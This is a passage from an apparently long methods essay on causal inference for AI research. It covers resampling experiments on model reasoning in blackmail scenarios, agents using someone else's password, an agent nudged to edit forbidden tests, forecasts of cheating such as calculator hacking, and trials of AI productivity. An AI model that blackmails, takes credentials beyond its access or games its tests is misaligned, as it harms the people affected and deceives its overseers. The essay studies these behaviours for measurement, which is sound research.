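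The evidence supports part of this objection. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. They wrote some of these by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. All of them had effects close to zero on the final decision. Sentences with the same meanings that they resampled from the model at the same point had larger and more consistent effects, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, a hand-written sentence left the surrounding text unaffected 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a resampled one.

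An experimenter who relies on hand-written edits could thus conclude that doubt doesn't influence the model, when the model had only ignored an awkward sentence. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found from inserting remarks are open to this criticism, but their results from removal are less so.

But who wrote the text can't matter in itself, because a standard language model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the text so far. If an experimenter pastes in the exact words the model would have sampled at that point, the probabilities of everything that follows are the same as if the model had written them. How well the words fit what comes before does matter, so the objection is strongest against a sentence the model would almost never have produced there, and it largely disappears for one drawn from the model's own continuations.

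However, larger effects aren't necessarily more accurate. A resampled sentence that expresses doubt may also contain a new plan, such as appealing to Kyle's better nature, and the plan could be what changes the outcome. This is the earlier problem of versions of a treatment. A hand-written sentence can express only doubt, but it sounds out of place. Resampling can also find a doubtful sentence only where the model had some chance of doubting, so its results provide little evidence about what doubt would do in a run where the model was already determined.

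### Does selecting among outputs bring the bias back?

Choosing resampled sentences by their meaning looks like the kind of selection that this method should avoid. For the next sentence alone, it is harmless. All the candidates follow the same text, h, and the random draws that pick the rest of the rollout are independent of those that picked the sentence, x. Nothing outside h and x can affect both the sentence and the outcome, so

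P(Y | h, x) = P(Y | h, do(x)).

Comparing runs that happened to mention a test with runs that didn't lacks this protection, because the runs had already diverged before the remark. The text has to be identical right up to that sentence, so using the same prompt isn't enough.

The bias can return when the experimenter selects continuations based on later text. Suppose we delete a sentence about blackmail and sample 1,000 continuations. In 600 the model keeps plotting, and 480 of those end in blackmail. In the other 400 it turns to something else, and 40 of those end in blackmail. The overall blackmail rate is 52%. The model restates the deleted idea in 540 of the 600 plotting continuations and in 40 of the other 400. Suppose also that restating it doesn't affect what the model does.

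If we keep only the continuations where the idea never returns, 60 plotting ones and 360 others remain. On average, 48 of the plotting continuations and 36 of the others end in blackmail, which is 84 of 420, or 20%. Removing the idea seems to cut blackmail by 32 points, although its true effect is zero, because we discarded most of the continuations in which the model was still plotting.

The formula for Macar and colleagues' second measure of importance has this weakness because it conditions on similar sentences being absent from all the later reasoning. The risk is greatest for plans, since a run can hardly end in blackmail without a plan to blackmail someone. Some of the importance they attribute to planning may therefore come from the selection. Their finding that self-preservation sentences look unimportant is safer, because this kind of selection would usually make a sentence look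 more important than it is.

The removals in Knecht and colleagues' experiment raise the same concern. They resampled until the model finished its reasoning without mentioning a test, and often reached their limit of 20 attempts. The successful attempts probably include too many in which the model happened not to suspect a test. This should exaggerate the effect of removing the remark, and may be one reason removal had slightly more effect than insertion a third of the way through the reasoning. This bias also makes their finding of a small effect more credible for the items they tested.

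An experimenter can avoid most of this bias by replacing single sentences instead of discarding whole runs. Each time the idea returns, the experimenter cuts the text just before that sentence, samples a replacement that doesn't contain the idea, and continues the run from there. In the example, a plotting model continues to plot without restating the idea, and the blackmail rate stays at 52%. The method fails if the model can't produce a sentence without the idea at that point. The experimenter should then report how often this happened instead of dropping the run.

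## Long runs in which each action changes the next

An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of choices, and each one affects what it has to deal with next. Suppose a coding agent needs a database that it has no permission to read. It can ask for access, work without the data, or use a password it finds in someone else's files, and each option leads to different errors and choices later. Hernán and Robins (2020) point out in their textbook *Causal Inference* that a yes-or-no treatment decision repeated 100 times has 2¹⁰⁰ possible fixed sequences, far more than any study could try.

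The missing permission is partly a result of the intervention and also a cause of later actions. If a developer tells the agent to check its permissions before it starts, the instruction may prevent the obstacle. An agent that does meet the obstacle is more likely to use the password. Hernán and Robins call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback. A confounder is a variable that affects both an action and the outcome, or shares causes with them, and here the intervention changes the confounder.

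### One obstacle and one shortcut

Suppose the instruction lowers the chance of the obstacle from 50% to 20%. In both arms, the agent takes the shortcut of using the password in 80% of runs with an obstacle and 10% of runs without one. The chance that a run does harm, such as damaging someone else's data, is 5% with neither an obstacle nor a shortcut, 20% with only an obstacle, 40% with only a shortcut, and 60% with both. The table shows the expected results of 2,000 runs in each arm.

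| Runs | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and shortcut | 800, of which 480 do harm | 320, of which 192 do harm |
| Obstacle only | 200, of which 40 do harm | 80, of which 16 do harm |
| Shortcut only | 100, of which 40 do harm | 160, of which 64 do harm |
| Neither | 900, of which 45 do harm | 1,440, of which 72 do harm |
| Harm, all runs | 30.3% | 17.2% |
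| Harm, runs without a shortcut | 7.7% | 5.8% |

The instruction's total effect is to lower harm by 13 points. Suppose the developer plans to lock the passwords away and wants to know whether the instruction would still be useful. Among runs without a shortcut, harm is only 1.9 points lower with the instruction, so the instruction seems to add little.

That figure is too low because the agent usually responds to an obstacle by taking the shortcut. Dropping the shortcut runs removes 80% of the runs with an obstacle but only 10% of the others. An obstacle then appears in 18% of the remaining runs without the instruction and 5% of those with it, a gap of 13 points compared with 30 over all runs. When the agent doesn't take the shortcut, an obstacle raises the risk of harm by 15 points. The 13-point gap in obstacles therefore produces a 1.9-point gap in harm, while the full 30-point gap would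 produce 4.5.

Comparing only runs that match on obstacles and shortcuts makes the error worse. Among runs with an obstacle and no shortcut, the harm rate is 20% in both arms, and among runs with neither, it is 5% in both. The instruction appears to have no effect because it works by preventing obstacles, and this comparison holds obstacles fixed.

### Robins's g-formula

James Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), his interest came partly from his work as a doctor, adjusting treatments as patients' results changed, and also from the healthy worker survivor effect, a puzzle in occupational health. People who fall ill tend to leave a job, so those exposed to its hazards for longest can look surprisingly healthy.

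In the example, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the obstacle rate in each arm, using all runs. The shortcut comes after the obstacle, so blocking shortcuts would not change this rate.
2. Find the rate of harm among runs without a shortcut, separately for runs with and without an obstacle. If nothing else affects both the shortcut and the harm, these runs are a fair sample of how the others would have gone without it.
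3. Average the two rates of harm, weighting them by the obstacle rate from the first step.

With shortcuts blocked, harm would therefore be

- without the instruction: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
- with the instruction: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8.0%

The difference of 4.5 points is a controlled direct effect, estimated from runs in which nobody set the choice.

For a longer run, let a be the sequence of actions to evaluate and l a sequence of observations the agent might meet. The average outcome is

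E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, l] × Π P(lₖ | earlier actions and observations).

The sum covers every possible l, and the product is the probability that l occurs if the agent takes the actions in a. Hernán and Robins describe this as a simulation in which the analyst fixes the actions and lets everything else happen as often as it does in the data.

They also apply the formula to an invented trial in which 32,000 people with HIV may receive a treatment at two points in time. The treatment has no effect on their final health score. The first treatment raises their count of immune cells, and people with a low count are more likely to get the second. The count is a collider because it is affected by both the first treatment and the hidden severity of each person's illness, which also affects the final score. As a result, among people with the same count, those treated twice score 8 points lower than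 those never treated. Ignoring the count gives a difference of 13.3 points. The g-formula correctly gives both groups an average score of 60.

In practice, an analysis with many steps needs a statistical model for each part of the formula. Errors in those models can also produce a false effect. This problem, known as the null paradox, led Robins to develop other methods.

### What a transcript leaves out

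The g-formula requires the data to include everything that affects both an action and the outcome, a condition statisticians call sequential exchangeability. Language-model agents seem well suited to it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats each action as a random draw that depends only on the text in the model's context so far, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all previous messages. As with single sentences in the last section, the model's unlogged internal state therefore can't be a hidden cause, provided the transcript is complete and the model stays the same.

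No two long transcripts are the same, so an analyst has to summarize them. A summary might record a tool error but omit signs that the model was treating the task as hopeless, which could affect both its next action and the result. Logs may also omit text that was in the model's context, such as reasoning that a provider hides, or combine runs from several model versions.

The other main requirement, positivity, is that every action under study must sometimes occur in every relevant state. Suppose half of the obstacles are minor and half are severe, and the agent takes the shortcut after 60% of the minor ones and all of the severe ones. It still takes the shortcut after 80% of obstacles overall, but every run with an obstacle and no shortcut now involves a minor one. If severe obstacles would lead to harm 50% of the time without a shortcut, the correct figures with shortcuts blocked are 20%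 and 11%. Estimates from a log that records only whether there was an obstacle are still 12.5% and 8.0%. Recording the severity would expose the problem but not solve it, because no run shows what happens when the agent meets a severe obstacle and doesn't take the shortcut.

The g-formula predicts what would happen if the agent behaved as it does when it chooses not to use the password. Blocking the password may have a different effect, because an agent that tries it and finds it locked may look for another shortcut.

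### Reweighting old runs

Weighting the runs can give the same answer. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To evaluate a policy that never takes the shortcut, the developer discards the runs that took it and weights the rest to make up for them. After an obstacle, the agent avoids the shortcut one time in five, so each run that avoids it counts five times. Without an obstacle, the agent avoids the shortcut nine times in ten, so each run that avoids it counts 1.11 times. In the arm without the instruction, the 40 harmful runs with an obstacle count as 200 and the 45 without one count as 50, for a total of 250, or 12.5% of 2,000.

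Off-policy evaluation uses runs from an old policy μ to estimate the results of a new policy π. Each run's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the action's probability under π divided by its probability under μ.

Long runs are a problem because the weights multiply. Suppose an agent has 50 opportunities to take a shortcut and avoids each with probability 0.9. Only about 10 of 2,000 runs avoid all of them, and each of those counts 194 times. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance may grow exponentially with the length of the run, a problem that *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the "curse of horizon". Collecting more varied data isn't enough to prevent this. The variance still grows exponentially when the old policy picks actions uniformly at random and the new one always picks a particular action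 (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025).

A developer with access to an agent's token probabilities doesn't need a statistical model of how the agent chooses, whereas medical researchers usually have to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a drug. But a long run contains many tokens, and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that multiplying their probability ratios gives severe variance. If two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, and these differences are independent, the logarithm of a run's weight has a standard deviation of about 10 over 10,000 tokens. A run whose log weight is one standard deviation above average then counts about 22,000 times as much as a run with an average log weight. Training methods often correct each token separately instead, which is more stable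 but doesn't give an unbiased estimate for the whole run.

Token probabilities also don't directly give the probability of an *action*, since an agent can express the decision to use the password in countless wordings. The developer can estimate that probability by sampling repeatedly from the same state, which also avoids giving weight to irrelevant differences in wording. Token probabilities don't help with actions the old agent never took. Some methods weight by how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there, instead of multiplying along the run. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that even with these methods, more logs from the old policy can't provide data on combinations of state and action that it never visits.

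Another approach, similar to the g-formula, is to train a simulator on the old runs and let the new agent act inside it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does this for logs from an unknown mixture of models, where the weights aren't available. This introduces a different error that also grows with the length of the run, because, as *STITCH-OPE* (2025) notes, mistakes in a learned simulator compound.

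### Randomising again during the run

A developer who can still run the agent can avoid most of these assumptions. In a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial, researchers randomise people at the start, observe how they respond, and then randomise them again. *Cost Effectiveness Analyses for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2025) cites such trials on weight loss, opioid prescribing and student drinking. In the shortcut example, the developer would first randomise the instruction and then, after each agent had either met the obstacle or not, flip a coin to decide whether to lock the passwords. Comparing all the locked runs would give the 12.5% and 8.0% directly, regardless of how the agent decides when to take shortcuts.

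A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant's treatment many times. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. In τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service job, they paused the agent whenever it proposed using a tool. A coin flip then decided whether the tool ran immediately or a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the proposal first. Two agents, one based on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5, each completed 2,280 runs.

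The coin flip comes after the agent's proposal, so it is safe to analyse one kind of proposal separately. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a proposed order cancellation increased the chance that the whole task succeeded, while the interval for the effect of reviewing payment changes included zero. For Haiku, reviewing read-only calls had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

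These are the effects of a review when later proposals still have a 50% chance of review. The effect of one review with no later ones is harder to estimate. If an agent makes ten proposals, only one run in 1,024 gets no reviews, so weighting would discard nearly all the data. Sawarni and colleagues instead use a structural nested mean model, a method Robins developed. It assumes that a simple formula relates a review's effect to recorded features of the run, such as earlier errors. The analyst can then subtract the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's outcome.

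To check this assumption, they used the model to predict the benefit of nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. They then ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each policy. The predictions and the direct runs both showed a benefit for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight. This is good evidence for the method on this task, although some of the intervals are wide.

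In ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, the gain for a tool that constructs timestamps was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). That tool is worth a follow-up test, but there were 49 overlapping groups and no correction for multiple comparisons, so a few intervals could exclude zero by chance.

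The third experiment tested an intervention meant to increase rule-breaking. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at programming problems, some with contradictory tests, and was forbidden to edit the tests. After each of the first five failures, it randomly received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rule. The note encouraging violations raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9).

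Each figure is a fair comparison, but the difference between them doesn't show that running out of attempts makes the agent easier to corrupt. A run ended when the agent succeeded, reported a contradiction or committed a detected violation, so the runs that reached a fifth failure are a selected group, and earlier notes affected which runs got that far. The same caution applies to trials in which participants control how often randomisation happens. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomised psychotherapy students after each practice session, but the students decided when to start one, so those who practised more often contribute more to the average.

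### Branching from a saved state

The other design saves a state partway through a run and starts several continuations from it, each with a different action. The last section described this for single sentences. For an agent, the experimenter also has to restore its surroundings, such as files, databases and the results of earlier tool calls. Shah leaves out real tools with side effects because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

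Branching also takes less total run time than starting each run from the beginning. If reaching the saved state takes time C_p and each continuation takes C_c, then K separate runs take K(C_p + C_c), while branching takes C_p + K·C_c, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) sets out. If the state takes two hours to reach, 20 one-hour continuations take 22 hours with branching instead of 60.

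In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used branching to study when a struggling agent should hand its task to a stronger one. They replayed agents to saved points in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and tried continuing, handing over and quitting from each point. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%, because some tasks could not be rescued. A high risk of failure is therefore a poor guide to whether help is worthwhile.

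They next trained two otherwise identical controllers, one to predict failure and one to predict the value of handing over. With an ideal expert as the stronger agent, regret, the average loss compared with the best branch, was 0.51 for the first controller and 0.09 for the second. In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on branch outcomes succeeded on 45% of tasks and handed over on 35%. A controller triggered by predicted failure succeeded on 37% and handed over on 48%.

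In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a milder form of help. They gave an agent an outdated or missing observation, then split the run into one branch that continued and one that requested a fresh observation. Because they ran the model, Qwen3-14B, without random sampling, each branch had a definite outcome, and they could count how many runs the refresh rescued and how many it spoiled. A rule trained on these pairs raised success on new tasks from 70.33% to 73.33% and never triggered a refresh when the observation was correct. That is a net gain of nine runs out of 300, seven of them among the 75 with the more outdated observation, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

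Branching can also test the effect of what the agent was given. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays a search agent from a logged point with one of ten retrieved documents removed, and repeats this for every document at every search.

#### Choosing the baseline

To find the step that caused a failure, Shah resamples one step, lets the agent continue, and compares the new outcomes with the original run. Because the agent also makes every later choice again, an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates this with an invented four-step run. The second step looks something up, and the fourth follows the result 90% of the time. The first and third steps do nothing. The second and fourth steps are each worth 0 or 1, and the score is their average. The original run scored 1.

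| Step drawn again | Change from the original run | Change from new continuations that keep the step |
|---|---|---|
| First (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second (lookup) | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Third (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The irrelevant first step looks exactly as important as the lookup when each is compared with the original run. Shah deals with this by selecting the last step at which a new draw still changes the outcome, which would be the fourth here. Mahale reuses the original run's random numbers, which gives zero for the irrelevant steps but also, in about one run in ten, for the lookup. The comparison in the last column avoids both problems because it redraws later choices on both sides, but it requires twice as many continuations.

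If the model always takes the same action at some step, no baseline helps. Resampling the step returns the same action, so the estimated effect is zero no matter how much of the run depends on that action. To measure the effect, the experimenter has to force a different action.

### Effects in states the old agent reached

Saved states come from a particular policy, and an effect averaged over them may not hold for another policy. In the shortcut example, locking the passwords reduces harm from 52% to 20% in runs with an obstacle, and from 8.5% to 5% in runs without one. Half the states from the agent without the instruction involve an obstacle, so the lock prevents harm in 17.8% of runs on average. Once the developer adds the instruction, obstacles occur in only 20% of runs, and the lock prevents harm in 9.2%. Testing the lock on the old states would overstate its benefit for the new agent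 almost twofold.

The averages that Sawarni and colleagues report have the same limit. Even when they estimate the effect of a review that no later reviews follow, they average over states the agent reached while about half of its proposals were being reviewed.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much this matters for OpenAI's chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, they took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. After GPT-5.4's release, they repeated the process with its own conversations to see how much of the forecast error came from using GPT-5.2's.

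For most kinds of misbehaviour, the old conversations were a reasonable substitute. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences in the environment, such as tools that behaved unrealistically, caused larger errors. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

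This is encouraging for conversations, but Williams and colleagues replaced only one reply at a time. Over hundreds of actions, a new agent can move much further from the states its predecessor reached. If both agents reach the same kinds of states at different rates, the developer can estimate the effect in each kind and reweight, as with the obstacles above. But if the new agent opens a system that the old one never touched, the old runs contain nothing to reweight, so the developer needs to save states from the new agent's runs.

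## Studies in which people decide whether and how to use AI

Experimenters can't return people to a saved state and have them choose again. People in a study of AI tools also make at least three choices that can distort its result: whether to take part and with which tasks, whether to use the AI once they have it, and whether to finish. The first choice usually comes before random assignment and the other two come after it, so they distort the result in different ways.

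### Tasks withheld and tasks abandoned

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of two trials for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

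METR started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones brought more than 800 tasks. In an update the following February, METR (2026) estimated that permission to use AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these estimates of the effect unreliable because of what developers did before and after each task was randomly assigned.

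Before randomization, a growing share of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Among developers whom METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. After randomization, some developers were less likely to complete a task if it was assigned to the no-AI arm, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks.

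In an invented example that separates the two problems, a developer has 60 ordinary tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.5 with AI, and 40 long tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 10 with AI. A coin flip assigns half of each kind to each arm.

| What the developer does with the long tasks | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes all of them | 14 | 9.7 | −31% |
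| Withholds them before assignment | 10 | 9.5 | −5% |
| Submits them, then abandons those in the no-AI arm | 10 | 9.7 | −3% |

If a developer withholds long tasks from the study, the −5% result is correct for ordinary tasks and misleading only if read as covering all of the developer's work. If the developer instead abandons long tasks after assignment, those tasks remain in only one arm, so the arms are no longer comparable. AI saves 5% on ordinary tasks and 50% on long ones, so the resulting −3% isn't the effect on any mixture of the two.

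Before the coin flip, METR's developers forecast how long each task would take, so an analyst can safely compare tasks with similar forecasts. In the example, this recovers the 5% saving on ordinary tasks, but no long tasks would be finished without AI to compare with the long tasks finished with it. Losing tasks after assignment seems to have had little effect on the first trial's results. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had lost no tasks by accident, and the tasks that developers dropped on purpose looked ordinary.

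METR considers its new estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That is reasonable if developers withhold the tasks on which AI actually helps most, but the first group of developers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A little evidence suggests that developers can still rank tasks by how much AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the released data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, against 5% on the rest and 6% overall. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it widened the gap, and reports no uncertainty intervals. Assuming also that half the tasks and developers are missing and would resemble the high end of the sample, TFD gets a speed-up of about 20%, which it presents only as a rough indication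 of how much selection could matter.

AI tools probably improved between the early slowdown of 19% and the later speed-up of 18%, but the difference between the two figures isn't a reliable measure of how much. The first figure covers sixteen developers, and the second covers the ten who were still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

### Repairing the trial

METR lists six ways forward, three of which keep random assignment. The first is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which would make people more willing to accept assignment to the no-AI arm and finish their tasks there. The second is to give everyone the same fixed task. Developers could then no longer withhold particular tasks, though they would still decide whether to enrol and whether to finish. Fixed tasks can also be unlike real work. Becker and colleagues point out that an earlier trial,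 which found a 56% speed-up, had people write a very basic web server. The third is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This removes much of the reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects it to deter more developers and give less precise estimates.

The other proposals are to collect observational data, send out questionnaires, and test AI agents working alone. Testing agents alone raises none of these problems because no people take part, but that also means the tests can't show how much people gain. Records of people working with AI leave out the work they do without it. For this reason, METR (2026), which analyzes transcripts from coding agents, expects the time saved on recorded tasks to exaggerate the overall gain.

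Questionnaires are easy to run, but their answers are hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so selection on entry could be severe here too. METR's own staff, who know how far the first trial's developers had overestimated their gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the company's data, treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the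 whole company.

A short, well-paid trial with fixed tasks seems the best of the six for estimating an effect, provided the researchers account for every task they assign. Its estimate would still apply only to people willing to work without AI for a while.

Researchers also have to decide which tasks to hold constant, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now produces four documents and eight changes a day. The speedup is 33% if measured on the old day's work, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50% if measured on the new day's work, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. METR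 shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two speedups for someone who allocates time well.

This complicates the argument about withheld tasks. A developer who avoids submitting the 20-hour task might never do it by hand outside the study either. If so, AI has made a two-hour task worth doing rather than saved 18 hours, and the benefit may be small. Including every withheld task would give a better estimate of time saved, but could move the result further from the gain in value.

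### Access and use

These trials randomly assign whether people may use AI, but actual use can differ from the assignment. Becker and colleagues found no AI use in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings they labelled, and three breaches of the ban in 54 recordings. The effect of *access* is a total effect, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to buy licences. The effect of *use* is harder to estimate because people choose whether to use AI after they are assigned.

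Suppose a company gives a coding assistant to a random half of its programmers and measures the share of jobs each half finishes on time. Some programmers who weren't given the assistant use AI anyway.

| Group | Share of programmers | On time, without access | On time, with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI either way | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Use AI only if offered | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Never use AI | 30% | 80% | 80% |
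| Everyone | 100% | 61% | 66% |

Access to AI raises use from 20% to 70% and punctuality by 5 percentage points. But if the company compares users with non-users among programmers who have access, it finds that 60% of users and 80% of non-users are punctual, so AI appears to reduce punctuality by 20 points. The gap exists because the programmers who never use AI, perhaps the most senior, were already doing well.

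A per-protocol analysis, which keeps only people who did what they were assigned to do, has the same problem. It compares people who had access to AI and used it (60%) to people who had no access and did not use it (61%), so AI still looks slightly harmful.

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, show how to estimate the effect of use on the people who use something because of the offer. The calculation needs only the four averages that the company already has:

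1. Assume monotonicity, here that access never makes anyone stop using AI. The 20% who use AI without access would then also use it with access, and the 30% who don't use it with access wouldn't use it without. The remaining 50% use it because the company offered it.
2. Assume exclusion, which means that access affects punctuality only by changing whether people use AI. Access doesn't change that for the first two groups, so its effect on them is zero.
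3. The average effect of 5 points is therefore 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (the effect on the third group).
4. The effect on the third group is 5/0.5 = 10 points.

In general, with T for access and S for use, the effect is

(E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]) / (E[S | T = 1] − E[S | T = 0]).

Statisticians call it the complier average causal effect. The compliers form a principal stratum, so the earlier reservations about such groups apply, and the 10 points may not hold for programmers who never use AI. The formula can be applied loosely to the first METR trial. Dividing the 19% slowdown by a difference in AI use of about 78 percentage points gives a slowdown of roughly 24% on tasks where developers used AI because they were allowed to. This assumes the labelled recordings are typical of all the tasks.

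AI tools can easily violate the exclusion assumption. Programmers who use AI either way may use a free chatbot without access and a much better agent with it. Access then improves their work, although they are recorded as using AI in both arms. If access raised their punctuality by 5 points, they would account for 1 of the 5 points in the average, and the effect on compliers would be 4/0.5 = 8 points instead of 10. A company may also introduce the assistant together with training or tighter deadlines, which affect everyone. In the first METR trial, some developers worked in a different code editor when they could use AI, which could affect even tasks where they didn't use it. Among developers with comparable editors in both arms, Becker and colleagues found a 24% slowdown, so the editors don't seem to explain it.

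Monotonicity holds when people without access can't get AI at all. It may fail if the company bans personal chatbots when it provides its own assistant, because someone who dislikes the official tool might then stop using AI. Suppose 5% of programmers do this and lose 30 points, while 55% start using AI and gain 10. The average effect of access is 5.5 − 1.5 = 4 points and use rises by 50 percentage points, so the formula gives 4 / 0.5 = 8 points, although the programmers who start using AI gain 10.

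AI use is also rarely all or nothing. A programmer might ask a single question or hand over the whole job. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) found, in simulations based on a trial of a breathing device, that the formula was unbiased when participants used the treatment either fully or not at all. When use was partial, either the formula or the per-protocol analysis could be closer to the truth, depending on how patients' health affected their use.

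### Learning to code with help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) combines a randomised comparison with a comparison of people who used AI in different ways. The researchers gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

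According to Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score difference is a total effect on what people knew soon after one short session, and it may not predict effects on skills that take months to build.

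In the first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without an AI assistant used AI anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. In response, Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because participants with AI got through more tasks in the time allowed and so encountered more of the concepts tested in the quiz.

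All 26 people with AI completed the second task within the 35-minute limit, but four of the 26 without it did not. Had the researchers compared quiz scores only among finishers, they would probably have dropped some of the weaker hand-coders and exaggerated the harm from AI. They did disqualify one participant who ran out of time on the quiz and left four questions blank, as a rule they had registered in advance required. Registering a rule in advance prevents researchers from picking convenient exclusions, but it doesn't make exclusion independent of whether participants had AI. The exclusion matters little here, because adding a score of zero to the hand-coding group would lower its average by about 2.5 points.

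The comparison of styles comes from watching the recordings. Shen and Tamkin sorted people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
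| Began with questions, ended by handing over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people who coded by hand, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Readers might naturally conclude that AI does no harm to people who stay engaged, and Shen and Tamkin write in their abstract that the three engaged patterns "preserve learning outcomes". Anthropic is inconsistent in its summary, first saying that how people used AI "influenced" what they retained, and later that the analysis draws no causal link between patterns and learning.

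The caution is right, because participants chose their own style. Suppose AI lowered everyone's score by 17 points, and that the engaged half would have scored 86% by hand and the other half 50%. The table would look the same, and the average score by hand would be 68%, close to the 67% that the hand-coding group scored. People who ask conceptual questions may learn quickly with or without AI, and people who keep asking for debugging help may do so because they are lost. The data fit both this account and the more hopeful one, in which engagement protects learning.

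A further experiment could randomly assign one group an assistant that only answers conceptual questions and another group an assistant that only writes code. Companies already offer learning modes that work somewhat like the first. The experiment would measure the effect of offering each kind of assistant. Some participants would no doubt ignore theirs, so researchers would again need to distinguish the effect of access from the effect of use.

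### What users do after a refusal

Chatbot operators would like to know whether refusals drive users away, but an experiment would require the chatbot to comply with some risky requests that it would normally refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead uses the randomness of the model's sampling. In one set of GPT-4 Turbo logs, an identical request for a cartoon plot appears in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and complied once.

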